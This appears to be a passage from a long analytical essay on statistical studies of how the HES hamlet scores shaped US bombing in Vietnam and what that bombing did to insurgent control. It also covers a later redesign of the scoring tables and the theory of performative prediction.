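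The 1969 check is the most persuasive. In the second half of that year, the computer calculated the revised scores with the same kind of rounding, but planners did not receive them. If the algorithm had somehow separated safer hamlets from more dangerous ones at the cut-offs, the jump should have appeared in 1969 too, but it did not. The 1969 and later estimates for the next quarter differ by about 7 points, roughly three times the standard error of the difference if the two samples are treated as independent.

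The score might instead have affected bombing through ground troops, if commanders sent more soldiers to hamlets with lower grades and those soldiers called for strikes. Dell and Querubin found no clear jump in the next quarter in American or South Vietnamese operations, naval attacks, local militias or government development teams. The estimate for American battalion operations was 0.4 points, with a standard error of 0.5, so a large effect is unlikely. The estimate for friendly troops operating near populated areas was 1.6 points, with a standard error of 1.8, so an effect of a few points remains possible.

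They also searched the documents for other decisions that used the scores of individual hamlets. They found only the Accelerated Pacification Campaign, which had ended before the period they studied.

The main result changes little when the analysis uses a wider or narrower band around the cut-offs. When the trend on each side is a curve instead of a straight line, the estimates stay similar in size but become noisier, and some of the study's results are no longer statistically significant. Dell and Querubin have published their data and code, so other researchers can repeat the analysis or vary it.

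### Gaps in the evidence

Nobody has produced a planning document that shows an officer choosing a hamlet because of its grade. Dell and Querubin acknowledge that little information on targeting is public and that much is still classified. They infer that planners used the score partly from the jump itself. The inference is good, because the rounding could hardly have affected anything except through the printed grades. But the jump doesn't show who read them. It could have been a corps commander's staff, an Air Force planner or a South Vietnamese official deciding whether to approve a strike.

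The main measure of strikes comes from the HES, so the officers who supplied the answers behind a hamlet's grade also reported whether it had come under fire. An adviser who learned that a hamlet had dropped to a C might have become more alert to fire near it, or more willing to mention it. Dell and Querubin know of no criticism of the HES that suggests misreporting linked to bombing, which is reassuring but doesn't rule it out. The measure also records only whether there was any fire during a month, so a single shell counts the same as a month of heavy bombing.

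The HES measure includes artillery as well as air strikes. Dell and Querubin attribute the jump mainly to aircraft because ground troops did not move in response to the score. But a battery can fire at a different village without moving, which weakens this argument. American artillery also fired many rounds at regular intervals without a specific target, to keep the enemy uneasy, and hamlet grades could have influenced where those rounds went. Dell and Querubin reply that the result would still concern heavy firepower even if artillery contributed. That is a fair defense of their broader argument about the war, but the HES measure can show only that the score affected bombing, shelling or both.

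The Air Force's ordnance records should show whether rounding changed where bombs fell, but they are in poor condition. The Air Force changed its data system during the period, and some months appear in both the old and new systems with different incidents. Other months are marked as incomplete in both. The records give the approximate point where an aircraft released its ordnance, not what the ordnance hit, and researchers know only the center point of each hamlet.

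Even so, the records suggest the same effect. Dell and Querubin estimate that falling below a cut-off raised the tonnage dropped within five kilometers by 22 "percentage points", which presumably means 22 percent. The estimate is too noisy to prove the effect on its own, but it makes it less likely that the jump came only from how advisers filled in their forms. It is also the best evidence that aircraft were involved.

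### What was arbitrary

Even with the rounding, planners hit less secure places much more often, and large differences in the score generally reflected real differences in security, so the bombing was not random. Rounding could not turn a hamlet well inside grade A into an E. Whether it was wise to bomb insecure hamlets is a separate question.

Dell and Querubin's 2016 working paper describes how the cut-offs were set. Officers supplied probabilities for the revised HES, but the probabilities of all the possible answers for one kind of hamlet often failed to add up to 1, as they should. John Penquite, who designed the revised system, wrote that he had changed his mind about expertise on Vietnam: "There are no experts." The consulting firm then ran out of time before it had considered how to combine the submodels, and the decision tables were put together hastily.

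The cut-offs would have fallen elsewhere if a different group of officers had worked on the tables, or if the work had gone on for another week. Some hamlets that just missed a B would have received one, and others would have lost theirs. These hamlets' chances of coming under fire would have changed even though conditions in them were the same.

If planners had detailed intelligence about an important target, they would have bombed it whether the hamlet was rated B or C. Dell and Querubin therefore think the rounding changed decisions mainly where planners had little hard intelligence and relied on the score to judge whether a village supported the Viet Cong.

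## Statistical estimates of what the bombing did

American commanders expected heavy firepower to weaken the Viet Cong in the places it hit. General Westmoreland argued that artillery, bombers and raids would reduce the enemy's forces and destroy their morale. Leaflets dropped over the countryside also threatened civilians. One showed a field of rubble and warned villagers that their village would look the same if they supported the Viet Cong. Skeptics replied that unarmed villagers could not drive out armed guerrillas, and that killing civilians with bombs would help the Viet Cong recruit.

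A simple comparison of bombed and unbombed hamlets can't settle the dispute. Planners targeted places where the Viet Cong were already strong, so the bombed hamlets would have had more guerrillas even if the bombing had no effect. *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas, 2011) found that in 1969, strikes hit hamlets under full insurgent control about ten times as often as hamlets under full government control.

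### The cut-off as an instrument

The rounding of the HES scores offers a way around this problem. Hamlets just below a cut-off resembled those just above it but came under air or artillery fire more often. If the hamlets just below it later had more guerrillas, the extra fire is the likely reason. Economists call the cut-off an instrument, something that changes the treatment (here, bombing) but has no other connection to the outcome.

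The calculation is a division:

Effect of bombing = gap in the outcome at the cut-off ÷ gap in bombing at the cut-off

From the quarter after the score until the American withdrawal, the share of months with fire was 4.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below a cut-off than for those just above it. Dell and Querubin's estimates imply that the hamlets just below were also about 4.5 points more likely to have an active guerrilla squad in their village. Dividing 4.5 by 4.4 gives Dell and Querubin's coefficient of about 1.03.

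A coefficient of 1.03 is the effect of going from fire in no months to fire in every month, a far larger change than most hamlets experienced. The average hamlet in the sample had fire in 26 percent of months, so Dell and Querubin multiply 1.03 by 0.26 and get 0.27. Going from no bombing to the average therefore raised the probability of a guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points.

This conversion extrapolates beyond the evidence. Falling below a cut-off changed a hamlet's bombing by only 4.4 points, and the move from zero to 26 is about six times as large. The conversion assumes that every additional month of fire did the same harm. If the first strike on a village did most of the damage, or if villagers tolerated a few strikes and turned against the government only after many, the true effect of average bombing could be quite different.

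The estimate also covers only the bombing that happened because of a hamlet's grade. Hamlets that planners would have bombed, or left alone, whichever grade they received contribute nothing to the gap at the cut-off. Economists call this a local average treatment effect, the average effect in cases where the instrument (the grade) changed the treatment (the bombing). Dell and Querubin therefore present it as evidence about air strikes made with limited intelligence, and it can't show whether strikes on well-identified targets helped or hurt.

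### More guerrillas and weaker government

The table gives their main results for an increase from no bombing to the average amount. The ranges are approximate 95 percent intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Effect, in points | 95% range | Sample mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active village guerrilla squad | +27 | 5 to 49 | 38% |
| Active Viet Cong political organization | +25 | 6 to 45 | 25% |
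| Viet Cong extortion of residents | +23 | 2 to 44 | 27% |
| Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians | +9 | −1 to 18 | 16% |
| Local government collects taxes | −25 | −47 to −2 | 70% |
| All village committee posts filled | −21 | −40 to −1 | 84% |
| Access to primary school | −16 | −32 to −1 | 88% |
| Participation in civic organizations | −13 | −27 to 0 | 29% |

The result for guerrilla squads is especially important because their members were part-time fighters from the village. An increase suggests that more villagers were taking part. If bombing had only drawn in Viet Cong regulars from elsewhere, the squads would have had no reason to grow.

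All the estimates suggest that the bombing was counterproductive, but their ranges are very wide. An effect of 5 points on guerrilla squads would be a modest setback, while an effect of 49 points would be a disaster. The ranges for attacks and civic participation just include zero.

The central estimates also can't all be right for the average hamlet. If an average amount of bombing made a guerrilla squad 27 percentage points more likely everywhere, about 11 percent of hamlets would have had one without bombing, which is possible. But the same calculation implies that no hamlets would have had a Viet Cong political organization, although the Viet Cong had been organizing villages since before the Americans arrived. For a Viet Cong base nearby, the estimated effect is about 30 points, but on average only 22 percent of hamlets had one, so the share without bombing would be negative. The hamlets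 whose bombing depended on a grade probably reacted much more strongly than others, and chance has probably made some of these estimates too large. The direction of the effects is therefore more certain than their size.

A study that tests dozens of outcomes will find some effects by chance. To guard against this, Dell and Querubin combined the security questions using latent class analysis, a technique that sorts cases into groups by their pattern of answers. Average bombing lowered a hamlet's probability of being in the more secure of two groups by 17 percentage points, from a sample mean of 68 percent. The summary measure for local administration fell by 8 points and the one for civic life by 14.

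Government services deteriorated more slowly than security. Bombing had no clear effect on administration or schooling in the quarter after the score, and the losses appear only when outcomes are averaged over the whole period through U.S. withdrawal. Health care is an exception, with a positive estimate that is not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that bombing may have raised demand for care.

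The economic results are the weakest. Bombed hamlets seem to have had fewer manufactured goods, less surplus produce and fewer vehicles, but the summary measure isn't statistically significant. Manufactured goods were also slightly scarcer just below the cut-offs before the scores went out, so some of that gap probably already existed.

Bombing could have led people to join the guerrillas by angering them, or by destroying livelihoods they would otherwise have had to give up to fight. In a summary of their work, Dell and Querubin point to interviews in which Viet Cong prisoners and defectors described grievances against the government, especially after an attack had killed a relative. The economic effects were smaller than the effects on security and came later, which also favors anger as the main explanation, but the economic data are too noisy to rule out poverty as a cause.

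Kocher and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't depend on villagers' anger. When a government punishes only active supporters of the rebels, villagers can protect themselves by staying out of the rebellion. Bombs fell on supporters and non-supporters alike, so staying out brought little protection, and guerrillas may even have been better than farmers at avoiding the bombs. Kocher and colleagues call such violence indiscriminate, even when planners choose the village carefully, because the planners can't choose which people in the village the bombs hit.

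### What residents said, and what happened nearby

Most of these outcomes come from advisers' reports, but Vietnamese interviewers also surveyed residents. From March 1970 to December 1972, interviewers for the Pacification Attitudes Analysis System made monthly visits to six randomly chosen hamlets in every province, where they questioned fifteen people. Dell and Querubin compared the replies from hamlets on either side of the cut-offs. Residents of hamlets just below a cut-off perceived more Viet Cong terrorism. They also thought local officials did less to keep them safe and the police were less effective against the Viet Cong. More of them reported Viet Cong recruitment, though that difference is noisy.

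The surveys are valuable because the district adviser did not write the answers. But the sample is much smaller, about a year of the monthly files is missing, and villagers may have been cautious with interviewers working for the government. The researchers could report only the gaps in opinion at the cut-offs, not the effects of average bombing.

In their online appendix, Dell and Querubin checked whether guerrillas had merely moved into bombed areas from neighboring villages. If they had, the neighbors should have become safer, and the local increases in Viet Cong activity would have mattered less to the war as a whole. Dell and Querubin looked at villages within ten kilometers and at those in the same Viet Cong administrative district. They found few clear effects, and most of those were for the worse. In densely settled areas, for example, bombing one hamlet was followed by more Viet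 Cong main-force units and political activity nearby.

So there is no sign that the harm to bombed villages was offset by gains in others, or that the sight of a bombed village turned its neighbors against the Viet Cong, as the leaflets promised. But the estimates are again imprecise. For guerrilla squads within ten kilometers, they are compatible with anything from a moderate decrease to a large increase.

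Dell and Querubin found that bombing had no statistically significant effect on hamlets' population growth, and they conclude that it caused at most limited migration. They quote a peasant who moved to Saigon after his hamlet was destroyed, who said that a few neighbors had left for government areas but had to return because they couldn't make a living there. Some strategists had hoped that bombing would empty the countryside. The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in 1968 that "forced-draft urbanization" was moving people out of the rebels' reach and into cities the government controlled.

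The numbers don't fully support that conclusion. The central estimate is that average bombing reduced population growth by under 2 percentage points a quarter, but the 95 percent range runs from a loss of about 12 points, which would be an exodus, to a gain of about 9. Hamlets that emptied completely may also have dropped out of the averages, and George Allen of the CIA blamed American operations for the disappearance of some 2,000 hamlets. The study gives little support to Huntington's theory, but it doesn't rule out heavy flight from some places.

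### A noisy divisor

Dividing by the gap in bombing makes the result sensitive to errors in that gap. The estimate of 4.4 points has a standard error of 1.3, so the true gap could plausibly be 2 points or 7. If we keep the 4.5-point gap in guerrilla squads, the effect of average bombing is about 58 points when we divide by 2 and about 17 when we divide by 7.

Statisticians measure the strength of an instrument with the first-stage F statistic. With one instrument, this is the estimated gap in treatment divided by its standard error, then squared. It is 14.9 for bombing in the next quarter and 11.5 for bombing through withdrawal, and it is close to 10 for several of the outcomes in the table. Researchers long regarded 10 as high enough, but in 2022 the economist David Lee and colleagues showed that the usual 5 percent test is fully reliable with one instrument only if F exceeds about 105.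 With an F of 10, an estimate should be at least 3.43 times its standard error to pass a 5 percent test, instead of the usual 1.96. The estimate for guerrilla squads is 2.4 times its standard error, and no result in the table reaches 3.43.

That standard guards against the worst case, in which the hidden causes of bombing and of guerrilla activity are almost perfectly correlated, so it may be too strict here. Another test avoids the division by checking whether the outcomes jump at the cut-offs. If bombing had no effect, they should not jump, whatever the instrument's strength.

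Dell and Querubin checked the outcomes with the same 1,000 random shuffles they had used for strikes, and counted how many produced a larger jump than the real one. None did for guerrilla squads or the Viet Cong's political organization. One did for tax collection, two for primary schools, three for civic participation and 52 for attacks. These counts are strong evidence that outcomes changed at the cut-offs, but they don't show how large the effect was.

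The probabilities from randomly reassigning single hamlets are probably a little too low. Hamlets in the same village shared many answers, and reassigning them one by one would break up those groups and make chance differences look rarer than they were. For a small gap in bombing before the scores went out, the same exercise gives a probability of 9 percent, whereas the standard error that allows for grouping by village implies about 21 percent.

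Some results also lost statistical significance when Dell and Querubin allowed for curved trends. They had to fit one common curve on each side of the four cut-offs, because fitting separate curves for each cut-off made the estimates too noisy.

The instrument would fail if the grade affected a hamlet in some way other than through bombing, for instance if a district chief neglected a village after seeing its grade drop. The differences among the cut-offs provide a check. Bombing jumped and security worsened just below the A–B, B–C and D–E cut-offs, but neither happened at C–D. If the grade itself had reduced security, hamlets that fell from C to D should have become less secure too. Only 16 percent of the sample was near the C–D cut-off, which makes the check less convincing.

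Ground troops did not respond to the scores immediately, but Dell and Querubin estimate that average bombing eventually raised the chance that friendly troops would operate nearby in a given month by 17 percentage points. They interpret this as a response to worsening security. The estimated effects of bombing through U.S. withdrawal may therefore include harm, or protection, from soldiers who arrived after the bombs.

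### The adviser as witness to cause and effect

The same district adviser reported both the fire and the guerrilla activity. He might have understated Viet Cong activity after a strike to show that bombing worked, which would hide some of the damage, or overstated it to justify the strike, which would exaggerate the damage. Wartime studies found that advisers' security ratings were fairly consistent with other observers' ratings but that their development ratings were much less so. The results on schools and civic life therefore rest on weaker data than those on guerrillas.

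Dell and Querubin reply that the opinion surveys and the military's own records lead to the same conclusion. They also note that South Vietnamese officials kept the HES running for about a year after the Americans left. The estimated damage to security in that year was not statistically different from the earlier estimate, although no American adviser remained to defend the bombing. This makes it unlikely that American reporting habits account for the whole result, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a substantial difference between the two periods.

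Ordinary regression, which uses all the variation in bombing and adjusts for the adviser's earlier answers, gives a similar result. It implies that average bombing lowered the probability of being in the more secure group by 19 percentage points, compared with 17 from the cut-offs. Perhaps the adjustments removed most of the bias from planners' choice of targets. Dell and Querubin also suggest that opposite errors may have canceled out, or that the two methods may be measuring effects on different hamlets.

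### Bombing in September 1969

Kocher and colleagues studied an earlier period and used a different record of the bombing. They located each attack from pilots' post-flight reports and counted a hamlet as bombed if an attack fell within two kilometers of its center. They measured control using the HES ratings of Viet Cong military presence, on a five-step scale from full government to full insurgent control. Planners had not yet received the revised scores, so the rounding did not affect the bombing in this period.

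In September 1969, strikes fell near 896 of the 10,075 hamlets in the data. The table compares hamlets with the same level of control in July and gives the share under moderate or full insurgent control in December. It leaves out hamlets under full government control because strikes fell near only ten of them.

| Control in July | Not bombed in September | Bombed in September |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate government | 3% | 8% |
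| Contested | 17% | 21% |
| Moderate insurgent | 50% | 61% |
| Full insurgent | 84% | 92% |

Bombed hamlets did worse from every starting point in the table. But a planner might have sent aircraft because he had heard that the Viet Cong were about to advance, in which case the coming advance would explain both the strike and the later loss of control.

Kocher and colleagues tried to remove this problem with their own instrument, control of each hamlet in July and August. They used it to predict the hamlet's bombing in September, and then used the predicted bombing to explain control in December. They held control in September constant, so the method requires that control in July and August affected control in December only through September's control and bombing.

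Dell and Querubin object that this condition is unlikely to hold. A good instrument should be unrelated to the insurgents' initial strength, but this one is a measure of their earlier strength. The objection is convincing, and errors in the ratings make it stronger. If an adviser rated a hamlet too favorably in September, his July and August ratings would still contain information about who really controlled it, and would help predict its December rating even without any bombing.

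The size of the estimates is another reason to doubt them. One additional attack in September appears to move a hamlet about 1.4 steps toward insurgent control. When Kocher and colleagues recorded only whether a hamlet was hit, the estimated effect was 9.2 steps, on a scale where no hamlet can move more than four. Some of the excess may come from bombing in other months, since hamlets hit in September were often hit before and after. But an instrument with its own direct link to the outcome would also produce inflated estimates. A statistical test found no conflict between the July and August instruments, but a flaw shared by both could produce the same result.

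Kocher and colleagues' matched comparison is more believable. They paired bombed hamlets with unbombed ones that had similar populations, terrain, development, distance from the border, and July levels of control in both the hamlet and its district. Among contested hamlets, bombing lowered the chance of moderate government control in December by about 10 percentage points and raised the chance of moderate insurgent control by about 8. The association was stronger when they counted only attacks within 1.5 kilometers and weaker when they extended the radius to 2.5, as one would expect if the bombing itself had an effect. They acknowledge that matching can't account for factors they did not observe, and were most worried about the activity of ground troops.

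In the 1969 data, pilots reported the bombing and advisers separately reported who had control, so one person's bias could not easily create the link between the two. Dell and Querubin have a much better instrument than the 1969 study, but their main results take both bombing and control from the same set of reports. The two studies agree for different periods, which makes it considerably more likely that bombing helped the Viet Cong locally, although both depend heavily on the HES to measure the result.

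### Control and violence

Kocher and colleagues chose control as their outcome because a count of attacks is hard to interpret. The rebels may stop attacking in a place because they have lost it, or because they hold it so firmly that they have nobody left to attack. An earlier analysis of the HES by Kalyvas and Kocher supports this choice. They found that the rebels killed selectively, mainly where they had the upper hand but not full control. Government and American forces used indiscriminate violence mostly in the areas the rebels dominated. There was less violence in the most contested areas than in either of these.

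Someone who used violence to map the war would therefore have underrated the places where control was most disputed. The 9-point rise in Viet Cong attacks that Dell and Querubin report is also ambiguous by itself, because the Viet Cong could have been gaining ground or fighting to keep it. They were more likely gaining ground, since local squads and political activity also grew and tax collection declined.

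### The Army and the Marines

Dell and Querubin also compared how the Marines and the Army fought. The Marines commanded the northernmost military region until March 1970, and the Army commanded the region to its south. The Marines put small units in villages to work with local militias, and they built schools and clinics. The Army relied more on large operations and heavy firepower. In 1967 the Army took over some districts from a Marine division. Dell and Querubin cite the historian Austin Long, who found that 88 percent of the artillery rounds the Army fired there had no specific target. Refugees appeared five times as fast as they had under the Marines.

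The boundary between the regions followed old provincial borders. Dell and Querubin compared 302 hamlets within 25 kilometers of the boundary, using data from before the Marines left in April 1971. This is another regression discontinuity, but the cut-off is a line on the map instead of a value of the score.

| Outcome | Marine side compared with Army side, in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
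| In the group with better schooling | +24 | 10 |
| In the group with better health care | +56 | 20 |
| In the more secure group | +10 | 11 |
| Armed Viet Cong presence | −56 | 8 |
| Viet Cong attack on the hamlet | −48 | 6 |
| Active Viet Cong political organization | −2 | 4 |
| Months with air or artillery fire | −11 | 10 |

Armed Viet Cong were much less common on the Marine side, but the Viet Cong's political organization was just as active there. In 1966, John Hart of the CIA doubted that the Marines' hamlets would stay secure without Americans in them. This pattern fits his doubt, because small garrisons could keep armed men out of a hamlet without dislodging the Viet Cong's political agents.

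Residents of the Marine region also viewed Americans more favorably and had more confidence in the South Vietnamese government. They were 16 percentage points more likely to say they liked Americans and 38 points more likely to call the American presence beneficial. However, the surveys had reached only 13 hamlets within 25 kilometers of the boundary, so the researchers compared places up to 100 kilometers from it. Over that distance, many other differences between the regions could have affected opinion.

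Viet Cong attacks were similar on the two sides before the Marines arrived, and so were the height and slope of the land. Soldiers and Marines had similar scores on the military's entrance test. But maps from 1929 show more roads, and probably more military posts, on the Marine side. Army officers usually spent only six months of their tour in combat positions, while Marine officers could spend a full year. The 302 hamlets belonged to only 64 villages along a single line. The result for schooling loses statistical significance in some versions of the analysis.

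The comparison is consistent with firepower having done harm, but it can't isolate the effect of firepower. The Marines fought differently, built more and stayed in the villages, and any of these could explain the gaps. Dell and Querubin note that the comparison also can't show whether the Marines' approach was better than keeping American troops out altogether.

### Chechnya and the long run

The best-known contrary evidence comes from Russia's war in Chechnya. The political scientist Jason Lyall (2009) compared insurgent attacks before and after Russian artillery fire, in villages that were shelled and similar villages that were not. Attacks fell substantially in the shelled villages. According to Dell and Querubin's summary of the study, Lyall argued that the choice of villages was close to random because the gunners were often drunk and had orders to fire at random intervals.

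Kocher and colleagues call Lyall's study extremely careful and offer two explanations for the difference. One is that Lyall counted attacks, which can fall without any loss of rebel control. The other is that villagers may have been better able to force out rebels in Chechnya than in Vietnam. Lyall thought that shelling could push a community to act together against insurgents who had failed to protect it. This may have worked against the small, local Chechen groups, but the Viet Cong had a party hierarchy and help from outside the village, which made them much harder to force out.

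Evidence from other wars is also mixed. Dell and Querubin cite research that found more insurgent violence after counterinsurgents killed civilians in Afghanistan, but not in Iraq. The Vietnamese results therefore shouldn't be generalized to all bombing. They apply most directly to an insurgency with deep local roots and strong outside support, attacked by aircraft that could hit a village but not a chosen house.

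The economists Edward Miguel and Gérard Roland (2011) asked whether the most heavily bombed districts of Vietnam were still poorer decades later. They used distance from the old border at the 17th parallel as an instrument for bombing intensity and found no lasting effect on poverty. This doesn't contradict the wartime studies, because a village could lose its school and tax collector and gain a guerrilla squad in 1971 even if its district was no poorer than others a generation later.

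## Models of a better score and of feedback

Dell and Querubin measured the harm from the bombing more than forty years later. Jia and colleagues asked whether the military could have used its own records to notice the harm at the time and change the HES. They redesigned the decision tables and concluded that the HES had given many places too low a security grade and military factors too much weight. The method is careful, but the data come from a quarter in which planners probably never saw the scores.

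### Learning from a rule that never varied

Jia and colleagues used the 20 unrounded scores that fed the decision tables in late 1969 for each of 1,954 regions. There were far fewer of these regions than hamlets, and about as many as villages. Commanders targeted 1,024 of the regions with air strikes in the last quarter of that year. For outcomes, the researchers used the advisers' answers from January 1970, which placed each region in a better or worse group for safety, the economy and civic life. About half the regions were in the better group for safety.

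The researchers kept the order in which the HES combined its scores and changed only the outputs of the tables. They also required that a better input never produce a worse output. The two-way table has 25 cells and the three-way table 125, so without that requirement there would be 5¹⁵⁰ possible pairs of tables, a number with 105 digits.

A harder problem was that the HES's tables always gave the same grade to regions with the same scores. To learn how a B would have affected a region that got a C, we would look for a region with the same scores that got a B, but there were none. Dell and Querubin avoided this problem by comparing hamlets right at the cut-offs. Jia and colleagues wanted to regrade regions far from any cut-off, so they had to extrapolate.

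The same difficulty arises with the fixed scoring rules that help some American judges decide whom to release before trial. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and Imai, 2025) tries to improve these rules by choosing the one with the best result in the worst case. For the HES, Jia and colleagues used a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model that assumes similar regions have similar outcomes. The model started by assuming that moving a region by one grade made no difference, and departed from this only as far as the data required. The evidence for a change therefore weakened with distance from the actual grade, and the redesign moved no region by more than one grade.

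They also limited the chance of making some regions worse off. In their example, a population is split into two equal groups. One new rule improves the first group's result by 4 and worsens the second's by 2, while another improves both by 1. Both rules raise the average by 1, but the first harms half the population.

The redesign limits the average probability of harm over all regions and counts unchanged regions as zero, so a 10 percent limit is weaker protection than it sounds. If a new rule changes half the regions, and each of those has a 20 percent chance of ending up worse off, the average is 10 percent and the rule passes.

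In simulations, a limit of around 5 percent even improved the average result when the data were noisy, because it prevented changes based on chance patterns. But when the researchers assumed a smoother relationship and so extrapolated further, the new rules harmed more of the population.

### The redesigned grades

The table shows what happened when they changed only the last decision table, with safety as the goal:

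| Original grade | No limit on risk | 10% limit | 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No change | No change | No change |
| B | 1.6% raised | No change | No change |
| C | All raised | 94.5% raised | 1.4% raised, 3.4% lowered |
| D | All raised | 46.5% raised | 13.8% raised |
| E | No change | No change | No change |

The redesign raised most of the Cs and many of the Ds with no limit or a loose one, and changed almost nothing with the strictest limit. It lowered a few Cs, partly because of the rule that better inputs can't give worse outputs.

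The original three-way table, printed in full in the *Online Supplementary Materials* (2025) by Jia and colleagues, shows how heavily the HES weighted military conditions. A place with an E for its military situation and As for politics and for social and economic conditions received a D overall. If the E was for either of the others instead, it received a B. The redesign reduced the military score's influence and increased that of social and economic conditions. When the researchers changed every table, with the economy or civic life as the goal, enemy military activity and presence lost the most influence, while militia activity and law enforcement gained some.

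CORDS's analysts also reduced the weight of the military rating in 1971, making it equal to that of the political rating. But they gave the economic scores less influence too, while the redesign would give them more.

### Scores that planners had not received

Jia and colleagues say the revised HES was first used in the last quarter of 1969. But the Air Force report they cite for this predates the scores' release to planners, and Dell and Querubin found no jump in strikes at the 1969 cut-offs.

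If planners did not have the scores, changing a region's grade in late 1969 would have had no effect, and a sound method should find no benefit from raising it. The redesign found benefits for every C and every D, apparently with some confidence. If the model had given each change an even chance of doing harm, the 10 percent limit would have allowed changes in at most 20 percent of regions. The redesign changed nearly all the Cs and almost half the Ds, which together were probably well over 20 percent of regions.

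An invented example shows how a better grade could appear to improve safety when it did not. Suppose 40 percent of regions with an underlying score of 3.0 turn out to be safe, and 60 percent of those with a score of 4.0. The share of safe regions may rise steadily with the score, by 2 percentage points for every 0.1, or the better grade may itself add 20 points at the cut-off of 3.5. These explanations differ sharply only near the cut-off. Between scores of 3.45 and 3.55, the share would rise from 49 to 51 percent under the first and from 40 to 60 percent under the second. If few regions have scores that close to the cut-off, how much of the rise the model attributes to the grade depends largely on its assumptions about smoothness.

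The supplementary materials give some reason to suspect this. The redesigned scores rose further when Jia and colleagues assumed a smoother relationship, so the assumptions did influence the result. Weight shifted away from military factors at all three levels of smoothness they tried. That is reassuring about the choice of smoothness, but it would not make the shift meaningful if the grades had no effect to measure.

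A possible defense is that planners may have used the letters that the original HES was still producing in 1969. Since the old letters and the new scores described the same places, the model could have picked up some of the older letters' effect. But in that case the redesign would be correcting tables that hadn't yet influenced anyone. A better test would repeat the analysis for a quarter in 1970 or later and keep 1969 as a check, for which the method should recommend almost no changes. Until someone does this, the redesign is a useful demonstration of a method but weak evidence about the HES.

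### What "too insecure" means

Even with the right dates, the result would not show that advisers or the computer had graded the regions inaccurately. In the redesign, a grade is too low if a higher one would have led to a better outcome. An E could accurately describe a hamlet full of guerrillas, but the hamlet could still have been better off with a C, because the C would have kept the bombers away.

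These two purposes conflict. If strikes did harm everywhere, grading every hamlet in the country A would give the best results. Planners would learn nothing about security from such a score and would soon stop using it. The redesign assumes that commanders would have responded to the new grades as they did to the old ones, which is plausible for small changes but not for a general rise in grades.

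Another difficulty is that the method assumes one region's grade doesn't affect another region's outcome. Commanders received a weekly quota of sorties, so if a better grade spared one village, the aircraft might have bombed the next one on the list. Raising many grades at once could have shifted the bombing to other villages without reducing the total.

The outcome measures are also far from comprehensive, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge. They considered safety, the economy and civic life separately, and did not count civilian deaths or damage to Viet Cong supply lines. They looked at conditions in January 1970, right after the quarter's strikes, but Dell and Querubin found that the damage to local government and schooling took longer to appear. The same advisers supplied both the inputs and the outcome data.

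The advice to rely more on social and economic factors was risky, even though the revised questions were more factual. The redesign would have given more weight to the subjects on which advisers had agreed least with other observers in 1967.

### Two hamlets over a year

Jia and colleagues looked one quarter ahead. Over several quarters, strikes could change the scores that led to later strikes. A small model shows how large this effect could be.

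In the model, two hamlets have scores of 4.51 and 4.49, so the first is rated A and the second B. Their monthly chances of a strike are 5 and 10 percent, Dell and Querubin's estimates for hamlets on either side of the A–B cut-off. The other numbers are assumptions. Each strike lowers the score by 0.3, and security otherwise improves by 0.045 a quarter. The model uses a single score, although the real HES had 19 submodel scores.

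The expected number of strikes on the A hamlet is 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 a quarter, which lowers its score by 0.045 points and exactly cancels the improvement. The B hamlet's expected number is 0.30, which lowers its score by 0.09, for a net loss of 0.045 a quarter. After four quarters, the expected scores are 4.51 and 4.31, and the gap has grown from 0.02 to 0.20.

This calculation keeps each hamlet's chance of a strike fixed all year. In a real feedback loop, the chance would follow the latest grade, and that changes the answer considerably:

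| Assumptions | Expected score, started at 4.51 | Expected score, started at 4.49 | Gap in score | Gap in monthly strike chance, fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike chances stay fixed | 4.51 | 4.31 | 0.20 | 5.0 points |
| Chances follow each new grade | 4.48 | 4.40 | 0.08 | 0.5 points |
| Chances follow each new grade, and nothing else improves security | 4.30 | 4.13 | 0.17 | 3.2 points |

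In the second row, the B hamlet has a 73 percent chance of avoiding a strike in the first quarter. If it does, its score rises to 4.535 and it becomes an A. The rounding that first made it a B then matters only for hamlets that were hit before their scores could rise. Over the whole year, 46 of every 100 hamlets that started at 4.49 would avoid any strike, compared with 54 of every 100 that started at 4.51.

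In the third row, a B hamlet can't return to A, and an A hamlet that is hit drops to B. The gap in strikes narrows slowly. This is closer to what happened, since the measured gap was 5.4 points in the next quarter and still averaged 4.4 points through the American withdrawal. Dell and Querubin also report that scores tended to get worse over the period they studied. Judging by the model, feedback could have sustained the gap only if struck hamlets recovered slowly or not at all. If they recovered at the assumed rate, something else must have sustained it, such as outdated answers or planners' habit of returning to old targets.

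### When feedback settles down

Computer scientists study this kind of problem as performative prediction, which is prediction that changes what it predicts. The founding paper, *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Juan Perdomo and colleagues, examines what happens when someone trains a model, acts on its predictions, collects the new data and trains it again. They call a model stable if retraining it on the data it helped produce gives the same model. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) explains that a stable model's predictions fit the outcomes they bring about, rather than past data.

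Retraining reaches a stable model if the world doesn't respond too strongly to the model's changes, or formally, if ε < γ/β. Here ε is how much the data shift when the model changes, γ is how sharply the error grows as the model moves away from the best fit, and β is how quickly the slope of the error changes with the data and the model.

Suppose a village's danger next quarter is 10 plus half the danger that planners predict, because they bomb more where they expect more danger and the bombing raises it. If they start by predicting 10, they observe 15. They then predict 15 and observe 17.5, and the figures approach 20. If danger instead rises by 1.2 for each predicted point, the same starting prediction leads to observed values of 22, 36.4 and 53.7, and the figures keep growing until something outside the model stops them. In this example, the figures level off only if danger rises by less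 than 1 for each predicted point.

At the stable point of 20, the prediction is exactly right, but half of the danger exists only because planners acted on it. Perdomo and colleagues also define an optimal model, the one with the smallest error once its own effects are counted, and in this example it also predicts 20. Neither concept guards against the added danger, because both consider only prediction error. A planner who cared about danger would have to include it in the goal.

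A 2023 review, also titled *Performative Prediction*, describes later work that extends the convergence results to more realistic settings, such as those where several decision-makers retrain at the same time, effects spread through networks, or people lose trust in inaccurate predictions. Each result requires its own limit on the strength of the response. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) relates the theory to language models, which can gradually lose some of the variety in the original data when they train repeatedly on generated text.

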